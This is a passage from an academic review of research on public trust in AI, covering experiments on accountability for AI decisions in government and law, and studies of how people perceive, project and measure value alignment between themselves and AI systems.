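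Wuttke and colleagues apply this to governments that hand tasks to AI. An AI system has no interests, but biased data or a badly specified goal can still make its decisions depart from what the government wanted. The public is the ultimate principal, because citizens gave the government its powers. Control can fail in three ways. People may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions (a lack of assessability). The government may have lost the staff and expertise needed to take the task back (dependency). Citizens may have no effective way to challenge a decision (a lack of contestability). Of the three, this last failure comes closest to a lack of accountability.

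The theory predicts what Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success", in which AI makes government more efficient, people approve, and the government uses more of it. The problems of control then become more visible, and approval falls. The analogy is weakest on penalties, because only the officials or companies behind an AI system can be penalized.

Wuttke and colleagues tested the theory by analysing answers from 1,198 people in the UK, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. Each person read three descriptions of how the country might run a service, one each on tax returns, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Each description had five versions. In one, human officials did the work slowly and with occasional mistakes. In another, an AI system did it faster and more cheaply. Each of the other three repeated the text about the efficient AI and added a passage about poor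 assessability, dependency or poor contestability.

The efficient AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, or by 0.36 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But it also strengthened people's feeling that they had lost control over important decisions, by 0.36 points or a quarter of a standard deviation.

The passages about risks had larger effects. The feeling of lost control averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials, 5.36 among those who read about poor contestability, and 5.43 for each of the other two risks. All three passages also lowered trust in government below its level in the human version, more than cancelling the gain from efficiency. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

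Wuttke and colleagues compare each version with the human one. For accountability, it is more useful to compare the efficient AI with and without the passage on contestability, since the rest of the text is the same. Their averages imply that the passage added about 0.86 points to the feeling of lost control.

However, the passage describes much more than a missing right of appeal. In the tax case, the authority has cut so many staff that officials approve most of the AI's decisions without review. The AI also handles the first review of any objection, and taxpayers reach a human reviewer only if they go to court. The passage concludes that the reform has become "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Readers might have lost trust because of the job cuts, the careless officials or the passage's tone.

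Another problem is that the tax text refers to an "anonymous machine", and one of the two questions about control is whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Some readers may have repeated what they had just read. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the other two risks produced equally strong answers and their tax versions do not use the word "anonymous".

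That similarity is a reason for doubt, because if people cared especially about being able to challenge decisions, the passage on contestability should perhaps have stood out. They may have been reacting to bad news about the government in general. Testing a version with an unrelated drawback, such as high electricity use, would have helped to show whether they were. Readers did take in the contestability passage's message. In a pre-test with 301 people, it made them 0.9 points less confident that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state.

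The experiment is strong evidence that people trust a government less when they read that it has become unaccountable. It cannot show that a good appeals procedure would raise trust, because no version described an AI system that had one. It also measured trust in the government to act in citizens' interests and decide well, which a person could lose while still thinking the tax software is excellent.

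### Naming who must answer

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a scenario in which a city's social security bureau uses an AI system to calculate a person's welfare subsidy and its staff confirm the amount. They varied who must answer for the system (the AI itself, the company that developed it or the bureau's staff) and who will hold that party to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). This gives nine combinations of what Bovens calls actor and forum. The 978 participants, all in China, each read three of the nine versions and rated the decision for trust, acceptability and fairness, which the researchers treat as parts of legitimacy.

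Trust was 0.30 points higher on a seven-point scale when the bureau's staff had to answer than when the developers did. It was 0.10 points higher when humans of either kind had to answer than when the AI did. Participants also preferred accountability to citizens, by 0.12 points over political leaders and 0.18 over experts. Wang and colleagues had expected experts to do best, because experts can understand the technology. They suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government, but they did not test this.

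These differences are very small. The largest, between staff and developers, is about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the difference between humans and the AI is about 0.03. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing goes wrong in their scenario, and they expect people to care more about accountability after a failure. If they are right, which is plausible, a notice about accountability would do little for trust when people are deciding whether to use a system.

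The preference for staff has more than one explanation. Staff confirm the amount in every version, so participants may have thought the people who made the decision should answer for it. Or they may have preferred an office they could visit to a company they had never heard of.

Many recruits also missed the information about accountability, and 578 of the 1,672 failed an attention check that asked who had to answer for the AI and to whom. Some were no doubt rushing to collect their payment, but students are unlikely to read the small print of an email more carefully. Every version named somebody who answered for the AI, so the experiment could compare forms of accountability with one another but not with having none.

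Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared decisions that involved a human with decisions that relied on AI. They surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment, and randomly assigned each person to one kind of decision. People found the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every area except investment. This difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had an open personality.

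The survey does not separate accountability from the other benefits of involving a human, who can also notice an unusual case, show sympathy or use common sense. It therefore does not establish that people trust human involvement more because they want somebody to hold responsible. The exception for investment fits an explanation based on competence better than one based on accountability. Someone who loses their savings surely wants somebody to answer for it, yet people did not trust human involvement more there, perhaps because they think of investment as calculation.

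The National University of Public Service's *What do Hungarians think about artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports a similar attitude to machine learning in law. Respondents accepted a role for it but wanted humans to make the final decision. The same ambiguity applies here, since they may value a human judge as a person to blame, as a better decision-maker, or as both.

### Trust in AI companies and demands for regulation

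Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied what makes people trust the companies behind AI. They had 600 people in Singapore each grade 40 imaginary companies, and discarded the first 13 grades as practice. Each company had five features, each at one of three levels. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much a higher level of each feature added to a company's grade compared with the lowest level.

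| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of how the AI works | None | Selective: +0.87 | Full: +1.82 |
| Attitude to society | Envisions no benefits and ignores customers' feedback | Envisions benefits but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | The company's own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
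| Training data | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little data designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

A company with the lowest level of every feature got a grade of roughly 2.9, so full explanations made a large difference. But participants read only that the company provided explanations, and never saw one. A company could therefore gain much of this trust by announcing that it explains its technology, even if the explanations were useless.

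None of the five features is accountability in Bovens's sense. Prissé and colleagues describe attention to public feedback as a kind of societal accountability, and the table implies that it added about 0.84 points, the difference between the two higher levels in that row. But a company can listen to its customers even if nobody can question or penalise it. External standards are closer to Bovens's sense, because somebody outside the company sets them. They added less than feedback, and the descriptions did not mention who checks compliance or what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

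People may still care whether AI works, even though reliability had a small effect. Even the least reliable company made technology that could perform its tasks in standard environments, so nobody had to rate a company whose products failed. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) describes a University of Michigan and Michigan State University survey of 3,000 US adults in which trust in medical AI increased with its performance, approval by a regulator and the involvement of a clinician. Asking about approval is useful because a regulator can refuse it, but approval may reassure people mainly as a sign of quality.

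Opinion polls measure more directly what the public wants. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% considered independent regulation of AI important and 1% said it was not important at all. Most also wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI tools that cause harm (89%), remove them from public access (85%) and require safety testing (82%).

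Parker, an associate director of the institute, cites these results in an argument for stricter regulation. Questions like these are easy to agree with, because few people would defend keeping a harmful tool in use. But respondents also supported regulation when the question mentioned a drawback. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules.

How this support relates to trust is less clear. In the same poll, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Many people may want an independent regulator because they trust neither the companies nor the government. If regulation persuaded them to use AI, they might trust the regulator and only rely on the company, just as the staff rely on their sexist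 employer because they know the employer fears the law.

In the institute's 2024 survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten percentage points more than in 2022–23. They were predicting their own feelings and could be wrong. A regulator that publicly bans dangerous products also tells people that such products exist, and in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, reading about problems lowered trust sharply.

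### Who gets the blame after a mistake

In other experiments, participants read about a decision that has already gone wrong and judge who is responsible. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 a fictional legal case in which a recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each person read one of three accounts of how a human reviewer and an AI system had reached the recommendation, then rated how responsible each of the two was on seven-point scales.

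| The AI's part | The reviewer's part | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 | 3.15 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.52 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.73 |

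The more the AI did, the less responsibility participants assigned to the human reviewer. In the last scenario, they held the AI more responsible than the reviewer, although philosophers such as Ryan would say that an AI cannot be responsible at all. The disagreement may be partly about what "responsible" means, because the ratings combine blame and accountability with the AI's contribution to the outcome, which a machine can make. Liu and Li asked only about the AI and the reviewer, so participants who blamed the developer or the court could not report it.

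The reviewer in the last scenario, much like the secretary who approves 300 letters a day, had little control. The average rating was just below the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that readers noticed this and did not simply treat the nearest human as a moral crumple zone. But they had read a clear account of who did what, which the public seldom gets after a real accident.

Liu and Li acknowledge that the scenarios changed what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and the reviewer's chance to intervene, all at the same time. The study therefore cannot show which of these reduced the reviewer's responsibility. Eighteen of the 318 people screened are also missing from the analysis, and the researchers cannot establish from their incomplete records how many of them had already read a scenario.

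Trust in the AI system rose slightly as the system's responsibility for the mistake increased, though one might have expected it to fall. It stayed below the midpoint throughout. Readers perhaps assumed that nobody would let an AI do most of the analysis unless it usually did it well. Since trust can rise with responsibility, measuring blame is not a substitute for measuring trust.

Legal scholars have worried that judges will use algorithms as an excuse. A judge who follows an algorithm's advice can blame the algorithm if things go badly, while one who rejects good advice has to explain why. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public accepts the excuse. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone or with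 advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and follows or rejects any advice given.

In two US samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, respondents blamed a judge slightly more when the judge had received advice than when the judge had decided alone. Blame was higher by about 9% of the scale if the judge had followed an algorithm's advice and by about 6% if the judge had overruled it. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less for it.

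Both effects shrank in a third sample of 1,423 people and were no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that following an algorithm does not protect a judge from blame. Maggetti reads this research as showing that judges who use AI advice get extra blame, which is a stronger claim than Ozer and colleagues make.

In the third sample, people who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, and several commented that judging was the judge's job. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts placed about 33% more blame on the judge than people with the least. Ozer and colleagues advise caution about the finding on personal judgement, because other differences between respondents could explain it and the estimates are not very robust.

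Their results only partly match Liu and Li's. Both studies could mean that people assign responsibility according to control, since Ozer and colleagues' judge always makes the decision, while the reviewer in Liu and Li's last scenario does little more than sign it. But people assigned 1.12 points less responsibility to the reviewer in the middle scenario, who could reject the AI's recommendation, than to the one who used AI only to search documents. People may be stricter with judges because they hold a public office, or they may care about who did the analysis as well as who made the final decision. Neither study varied these factors separately.

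### Separating accountability from everything else

A better survey design would change one safeguard at a time. Gibbons (2025), in *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, registered a plan for such an experiment, in which 2,211 British adults would choose between pairs of computer programs that help social workers decide which reports about children at risk to follow up. The programs would differ independently in how accurate they are, how much the public can find out about them, and whether they make a preliminary decision or only a recommendation.

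This design measures how much people value each safeguard by what they would give up for it. Suppose people like two programs equally, one secret and one open to the public, but the secret one spares two more families in every hundred an unnecessary investigation. They would then accept two more unnecessary investigations per hundred families in exchange for openness. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. None of the planned features concerns who must answer for a mistake, but a researcher could easily add one.

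Even a perfect survey would be a limited test of trust, because trust is a willingness to be vulnerable and people who read about an imaginary tax office have nothing to lose. Field experiments study real decisions, so they can put something at stake. Margalit and Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. One of the two possible tasks paid three times as much as the other.

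Workers whose boss was an algorithm differed from other workers in how well they worked and how much time they spent, but not in their support for using AI in public decisions. Their views did not change even when the algorithm denied them the better task. However, some tasks involved sorting experts' comments about AI, and reading positive or negative comments shifted workers' views in the same direction, a change that lasted for days.

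This partly supports the use of vignette studies, because it shows that a short text can have a lasting effect on opinion. It also suggests that people's opinions about AI can change without changing how they behave towards a particular system, and vice versa. The readers who told Wuttke and colleagues that they wanted less AI in government might keep using an AI tax service that worked.

Margalit and Raviv varied who made the decision, but not whether anyone had to answer for it. No field study appears to have varied accountability alone. The university could run one with its mail assistant, keeping the software and staff the same and randomly assigning students to three groups. Two groups would have a working appeals procedure, but the letters would mention it to only one of them. The third would have just the ordinary complaints process. If the students who knew about the new procedure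 became more willing to let the assistant handle their requests, visible accountability would have raised their trust. The procedure would make the assistant more trustworthy only if someone used the appeals to correct its mistakes.

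## What it means for a person's values to carry over to a machine

An appeals procedure could overturn the refusal, but the student would have been better off if the assistant had weighed her emergency as the professor would. Accountability deals with mistakes after they happen, while the other condition for trust, transferability of values, might prevent some of them.

Researchers who write about "shared values" or "value alignment" between people and AI may mean any of four things, and any one can be true without the others. In the first three cases below, the company behind the assistant cares only about clearing inboxes.

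| Sense | What it means | A case where only this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Value projection | The user assumes that the system holds her values, without evidence from its behaviour | Before the assistant has written a word, the professor takes it for granted that it will put an emergency above a deadline. It will not. |
| Perceived value alignment | The user judges from its behaviour that its values, goals and preferences match hers | She starts out suspicious, reads a month of routine drafts and decides that it weighs things as she does. No emergency came up that month, and the assistant would have refused one. |
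| Actual value alignment | What the system does really matches what she values | The assistant would grant the extension, but she thinks all software is rigid and has never read its letters. |
| A match with the people behind it | Those who build or run the system share her values | The makers are former tutors who put students first. Their product copies old refusals anyway, and she expects nothing better of it. |

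The last row is closest to what the Bristol researchers called "value alignment". Users can seldom check what the people behind a system value, yet those people's choices may affect everyone who uses it. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) report a worry among researchers that a small group of developers could decide the values of a very powerful system, with large effects on people who do not share them.

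### Values, goals and preferences

McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably to describe what an AI system should match. They suggest treating these as three levels. Values are the most general and abstract, and people use them to form goals and judge what is possible. Goals are what a person pursues in a particular situation because of those values. Preferences are priorities among options and outcomes, and sometimes among the goals and values themselves.

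The professor values both consistency and care for her students. When a student asks for more time because of a busy month, her goal is to treat that student like the others, and she prefers to refuse. When the reason is a family emergency, her goal is to get the student through the degree, and she prefers to grant the extension. Her values are the same in both cases. The assistant had only a record of her preferences, and McKinlay and colleagues point out that someone examining a goal may be unable to tell which values led to it. A run of refusals could equally come from a professor who cares most about rules or from one who would waive them for a good enough reason but has not yet heard one.

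Much alignment research relies on this kind of record. A common way to train language models is to show people two answers, ask which they prefer and adjust the model accordingly. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values. Asking people directly about their values would not easily solve the problem, because many people struggle to express them without concrete examples.

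### Schwartz's values and their limits

Psychologists often use the list of values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, quote his definition of a value as a belief about desirable end states or ways of behaving. Such a belief applies across situations, guides how people choose and judge, and ranks above or below the person's other values. Security is a value by this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. Schwartz sorts values into ten types and four broader groups.

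| Group | Types of value |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those one is close to) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation |

The tenth type, hedonism, falls between self-enhancement and openness to change.

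Several experiments on AI measure people's values with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes imaginary people by what matters to them, such as someone who thinks it is important to help his friends, and respondents say how much each person is like them. Schwartz's theory concerns which values a person ranks above others, and two people who both care about tradition can still differ in what they would give up for it. Researchers therefore usually subtract each respondent's average answer from their scores.

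Even an accurate ranking may not predict what someone will choose in a particular case. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, give the example of a person who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order in a pandemic. They also compared Schwartz's list with values drawn from particular debates. Two groups of three researchers read samples of what Dutch residents wrote about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and about local energy policy, and made a list of values for each subject. The energy lists included energy independence and landscape preservation, which are more specific than anything in Schwartz's theory. Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policymaker, and they rated the values drawn from the debate in question well above Schwartz's.

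This is two people's opinion of what would be useful, and Liscio and colleagues did not test whether either kind of list predicts choices. Raters also found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values. But the professor's case supports the general point, because she would probably score high on both benevolence and conformity, and no developer could tell from those scores how serious an emergency must be before she sets a rule aside. The same caution applies to questionnaires that researchers give to language models. Hegemann and colleagues cite a study that found discrepancies between models' stated values and the actions they selected.

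The questionnaire can also be wrong about the person. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot called Day inferred people's values from their conversations with it. Participants compared a chart of these inferred values with a chart of their own survey answers, and could read how the AI had arrived at each score. Five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart. One realised she had misread some of the survey questions.

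Those five may have recognised a more accurate description of themselves, or the explanations may have persuaded them, since the chatbot also changed how participants saw themselves. If a user came to hold the values that a system attributed to her, the system's description would match her values, but only because her values had changed to fit it. McKinlay and colleagues count such changes in people's values among the risks that alignment research should manage.

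### Projecting values onto machines

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested directly for value projection. They asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet at given odds or give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average if told to decide for a user, and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. They saw the chatbot's instructions but none of its choices. (It was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though they did not know that.)

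On every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the chatbot chose. People's predictions also followed their own choices, so those who gave more to strangers tended to expect more generosity from the chatbot. Everyone was predicting the same number, so this pattern reflects differences between the participants, not the chatbot.

He and colleagues describe both errors with a simple model. Let *a* be what a particular person would choose, *m* the average of what people would choose, and *b* the amount by which the AI's choice differs from that average. The AI chooses *m* + *b*, but the person expects it to choose

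ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m* + *rb*,

where ρ and *r* lie between 0 and 1. The person projects her own preferences if ρ is above 0, and underestimates how far the AI departs from people in general if *r* is below 1. Suppose people give strangers 30 tokens on average, the AI gives 50, and one rather mean participant gives 10. With ρ and *r* both at one half, he expects the AI to give 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 tokens. Someone who knew the AI's habits would say 50.

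In a later experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants and projected their own choices about as strongly. People therefore seem to have a general habit of projecting their choices, which they extend to machines. Participants with more experience of AI were no better at predicting the chatbot's choices, and there was no evidence that they projected less. A newer model might choose more like the average person, which would reduce the error that comes from underestimating *b*, but would do less to reduce people's tendency to expect the model to choose as they would.

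People may also assume that a system is good because it is intelligent. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine experiments with 3,895 participants in total. They contrast this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis, gives the example of a chess computer, which would not start feeding the hungry however well it played.

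In most of the experiments, participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as very high or very low. Others rated the agent, read that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. Participants rated more intelligent agents as more moral, whether the agents were human or artificial.

A clever system may well understand moral rules better, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and justifying actions) from moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were. Greater intelligence raised ratings of competence most, but also raised ratings of motivation. In the study that made the agent more intelligent partway through,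 the AI's motivation rating rose by 1.07 standard deviations and Tom's by 0.56. Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

OmegaAI began that study with very low intelligence, and a machine that can barely do anything may not seem to have motives of any kind. Two of the pilot studies partly address this problem. They began with an AI comparable to current models, and participants still rated it as more moral once it had become more intelligent, although those studies did not measure motivation separately. In the last study, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

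The inference may be roughly correct at present. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead would have no reason to expect less agreement if a company released a capable model without that training.

These experiments concern morality in general, not whether a machine shares the participant's own values. A participant who expects OmegaAI to be fair has not said whose idea of fairness it will follow. Someone who assumes that a clever assistant is good, and that goodness means what she thinks it means, has projected her values onto it in two steps. The results of He and colleagues make the second step plausible, but neither study tested both steps together.

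### Measuring a perceived match

Watching a system at work gives a user some evidence about its values, and the Perceived Value Alignment Scale of Hegemann and colleagues measures what she concludes from it. They began with 1,429 items from questionnaires on related subjects such as teamwork and shared understanding. Rewording the items in general terms exposed many duplicates. They removed these and irrelevant items, which left 384, then dropped 110 that suited only certain kinds of system, such as chatbots. Seven experts rated the remaining 274 for relevance, and 106 scored above the midpoint.

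The researchers next recruited 607 people and kept 518 after removing careless responses. Each person watched or read about one of six systems, among them a self-driving car, a travel-planning chatbot and a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's will, and rated all 106 statements. Three statements fitted poorly with the rest. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and kept only those that belonged clearly to one group. That left 15 statements, which they cut to 13 after a test on a new sample of 259 people.

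The 13 statements form two groups. Eight measure value understanding, or whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why, such as the statement that it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure value manifestation, or whether the system's actions and results reflect what the user wants, such as the statement that it "led me away from what I wanted". The three levels of values, goals and preferences do not appear in the findings. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that users cannot observe values directly and must infer them from what a system does.

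The wording of the statements may partly explain why they divide into two groups. The statements about understanding are all favourable to the system, while those about manifestation are all unfavourable, and people sometimes answer the two kinds differently whatever the subject. The only favourable statement in the manifestation group was one of the two eliminated using the second sample. However, the two scores also respond differently to what a system does. When people watched a self-driving car make either a risky or a careful turn, manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations but understanding scores by only 0.24. Wording alone would not easily explain that gap.

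To test whether the new scale simply measures trust, the researchers gave 225 people both the scale and an established questionnaire on trust in automation. They calculated the ratio of how closely answers correlate across the two questionnaires to how closely they correlate within each one. A ratio near 1 would mean that the two measure the same thing, and the usual strict limit is 0.85. The highest ratio was 0.76, between value manifestation and belief that the system is reliable and competent. Ratios with belief in the developers' good intentions were lower (0.48 for manifestation and 0.58 for understanding), so people seem to distinguish between a system matching their values and its developers having good intentions.

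The scale is therefore distinct from trust, but it may be less distinct from competence. In another comparison, one version of a travel chatbot planned a cheap trip to London, England, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the request for low prices. People gave the second version much lower scores for alignment, although sending someone to the wrong country looks more like a misunderstanding than a difference in values. A low score may mean that a system has the wrong priorities or that it performs its task badly.

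The scale also cannot measure actual alignment. If the professor filled it in after a month of routine drafts, her assistant might score well on both parts, and the scores would accurately reflect her opinion. There is no standard for what counts as a high score, so researchers can only compare systems, versions or moments in time. All participants were English speakers from the United States and the United Kingdom, and most of the evidence comes from people who observed a system without using it.

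### Whether people want machines to act as they would

Much work on alignment assumes that a machine should do what a person would do in its place. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) distinguish three standards: how a human should act in a situation, how an AI system should act in it, and how a designer should program the system to act. To test whether people judge these alike, they gave 1,002 US adults a variant of the trolley problem. Four miners are on a runaway train that will kill them unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions of this scenario and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

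| Whom the participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers made them less willing to accept the sacrifice, even though every robot has programmers and mentioning them did not change what the robot did. The share who thought the train should be diverted was 10.4 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the robot alone, and 13.4 points lower for the engineers. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence of a difference from the repairman is weaker. The share was 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot than for the repairman, which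 could easily be due to chance, and 7.8 points lower for the engineers, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns one tragic choice into a standing policy, and people may accept the choice but not the policy. Or they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. When participants explained their answers, 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the robot alone. An AI model sorted the participants' explanations into themes, and Chen and Xie treat the results as tentative.

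Both explanations could apply to the professor. She might grant an extension to a student who tells her about a dying parent, but hesitate to have software grant one to everyone who says the same. She might also think a person should answer such a message, whatever the answer is. In either case, an assistant that perfectly reproduced her decision would not be doing what she wants it to do.

The experiment tests this indirectly, because participants judged a repairman rather than saying what they would do themselves. The trolley problem is also an unusual case. Chen and Xie cite earlier work in which people judged humans and machines differently, including a study where participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness above total welfare when sharing out scarce resources.

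People also reject some values for machines that they may prize in their own lives. Shen and colleagues asked 72 people which values AI should uphold in writing, education, public services and healthcare. Most disagreed that it should "choose own goals", although the outputs of the language models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed with the statement. A user who ranks independence first among Schwartz's basic values presumably wants software that respects her independence rather than software that acts independently. Copying her questionnaire scores into the system would therefore be a poor way to carry her values over.

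### Values that a machine embodies but does not hold

A critic could say that an AI system that meets every standard discussed so far still isn't concerned about anything, just as a speed bump outside a school embodies somebody's concern for children without having any itself. Myers and Everett argue that training a model on human feedback makes it comply with people's preferences without giving it any intrinsic concern for their welfare. They compare such a model to intelligent psychopaths, who may be able to predict and repeat other people's moral judgements without being moved by them. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about what is desirable, and it is at least doubtful that a mail assistant has such beliefs. On this view, some effects of the professor's values carry over to the assistant, but the values themselves do not.

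A natural reply is that users only need the system to behave suitably. McKinlay and colleagues hold that a misaligned system is dangerous because of its effects on outcomes, not its capacity for thought. A letter granting the student the extension she needed would have helped her just as much if the assistant did not care about her. Philosophers who think that trust requires goodwill would say that the professor could then only rely on the assistant, not trust it, but reliance may be all she wants from software that sorts her mail.

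The reply is correct for any single letter. But conduct must also be suitable in situations nobody has tested, and there it helps to know whether someone holds a value. A colleague who cares about students will notice when a student mentions a bereavement and asks for nothing, while an assistant that has only matched the professor's past answers may send only a polite acknowledgement.

However, a system might apply the same priorities to unfamiliar cases without feeling any concern, and a person who sincerely cares about students can still misjudge what they need. In practice, a user needs to know how far a system's good conduct extends beyond the cases it has already handled. There is no agreed test for whether software cares, but the professor can write a dozen awkward messages and see how the assistant answers them. The next real student may still have a problem unlike any of those.

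## Whether people trust systems that share their values

If the professor wrote her dozen awkward messages and liked the answers, she would have some reason to trust her assistant. But people may also trust a system more because it seems to share their values, even if they have not tested it. Psychologists studied this tendency long before chatbots existed, mostly by asking people about hazardous technologies.

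### Salient value similarity

Few people can judge whether a nuclear reactor is safe, so they have to decide whether to trust those in charge of it. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) proposes that people trust those who seem to share their salient values, meaning the values that matter to them in that situation. A mother living near a reactor may want to know whether its regulator puts safety above cheap electricity, but not care what the regulator thinks about tradition.

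Siegrist and colleagues surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which shared values lead to trust, and trust leads people to see more benefits and fewer risks in a technology. They define social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, medicine or public safety. Their theory is therefore about people and institutions, but researchers who apply it to AI usually substitute the machine for the institution.

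A later paper, *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), separates trust, which rests on similar values, from confidence, which rests on performance. This is close to the distinction between moral trust and performance trust. This separation suggests that a user who shares a system's values should expect it to have the right aims, but not to be more competent as a result.

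A survey can't easily establish whether perceived similarity of values leads to trust or the other way round. Someone who already dislikes genetically modified food may distrust the regulator that approves it, and conclude that the regulator has the wrong values. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, therefore included people's existing attitudes alongside value similarity in their model of trust, and tested it on three British datasets about genetically modified food. Surveys about trust in AI have the same problem.

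### Five agents and a hostage

An early experiment on AI, *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), controlled how similar each system's values were to its user's. The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and kept the 89 who passed an attention check. They used Schwartz's questionnaire to rank ten values for each participant, then gave each person five artificial agents. One agent promoted the person's two highest values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the two lowest.

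Participants had to rescue a hostage from a building in a marketplace. All five agents gave the same report of gunpowder traces and the same recommendation to wear protective gear. Each then added advice that expressed its two values. For example, an agent that stood for security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police, as the law requires, but to choose their own equipment. Participants heard the agents in random order and, after each one, rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

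Agents that scored higher on similarity also tended to score higher on trust. The Kendall correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.46. Without ties, this would mean that the agent with the higher similarity score also had the higher trust score in about 73% of pairs of ratings. Similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust (r² = 0.308).

But the attempt to control similarity failed. Participants rated the second and third agents as more similar to themselves than the first, which the researchers had built from the participants' highest values. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore dropped the five categories and analysed only the participants' ratings, so their result is a correlation between two opinions that the same person gave about the same agent within a few minutes.

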